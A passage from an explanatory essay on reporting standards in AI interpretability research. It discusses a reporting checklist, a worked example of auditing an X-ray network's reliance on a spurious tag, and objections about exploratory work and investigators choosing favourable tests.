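Joshi and colleagues offer a checklist for reporting results. Under it, researchers state what they measured, which rung their method reaches and which rung their claim is on. If the claim is on a higher rung than the method, they should do a stronger experiment or weaken the wording. They also report which alternatives they have not ruled out, what they varied to see whether the result was stable, and where the conclusion stops applying. For heatmaps, Sarpong and Commey add the assumptions behind the calculation, such as the baseline and how the method alters the input.

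The X-ray auditor could report that pasting this tag onto 200 negative images turned 75 per cent of them positive, compared with 6 per cent for a blank patch, and that removing it from 100 tagged positive images changed the result for 20 per cent. The auditor should also name the hospitals, describe what replaced the removed tags, and say that the tests did not identify the other evidence in the 80 images that stayed positive. The results show that the tag has a substantial effect, but they do not establish that the network diagnoses pneumonia from it.

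### Objections to the procedure

Researchers exploring a network need freedom to follow hunches. Running a null test on every odd heatmap would slow them down and might make them discard good ideas too early. Advocates of stricter testing largely agree. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step, Joshi and colleagues say their checklist should not discourage exploratory work, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such work from its framework. The stricter testing applies once a researcher presents an idea as a finding. By then the researcher also needs fresh data, because the images that suggested a hypothesis will usually seem to support it.

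Others think better methods matter more than better statistics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many recent improvements, such as random baselines and limits on how complex a probe can be, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This answers only part of the objection, because some questions do need new methods. Comparing a coarse heatmap with those from random networks won't enable it to distinguish a dog's fur from its eyes, however many networks are used. But researchers still need to test whether a new method works, and a null baseline often takes little computation. Many explanation methods need no retraining, and some baselines need only one run of the network.

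A harder problem is that investigators choose their own tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that its framework lets them choose a claim and a measure that favour a preferred explanation, as long as they report the choice. An auditor who wanted to clear the X-ray network could publish only the removal test, with accurate numbers and a correct margin of error. Writing down the claim and the planned tests before seeing any results would make this harder, but someone else would still have to ask why the plan did not include pasting the tag onto a negative image.
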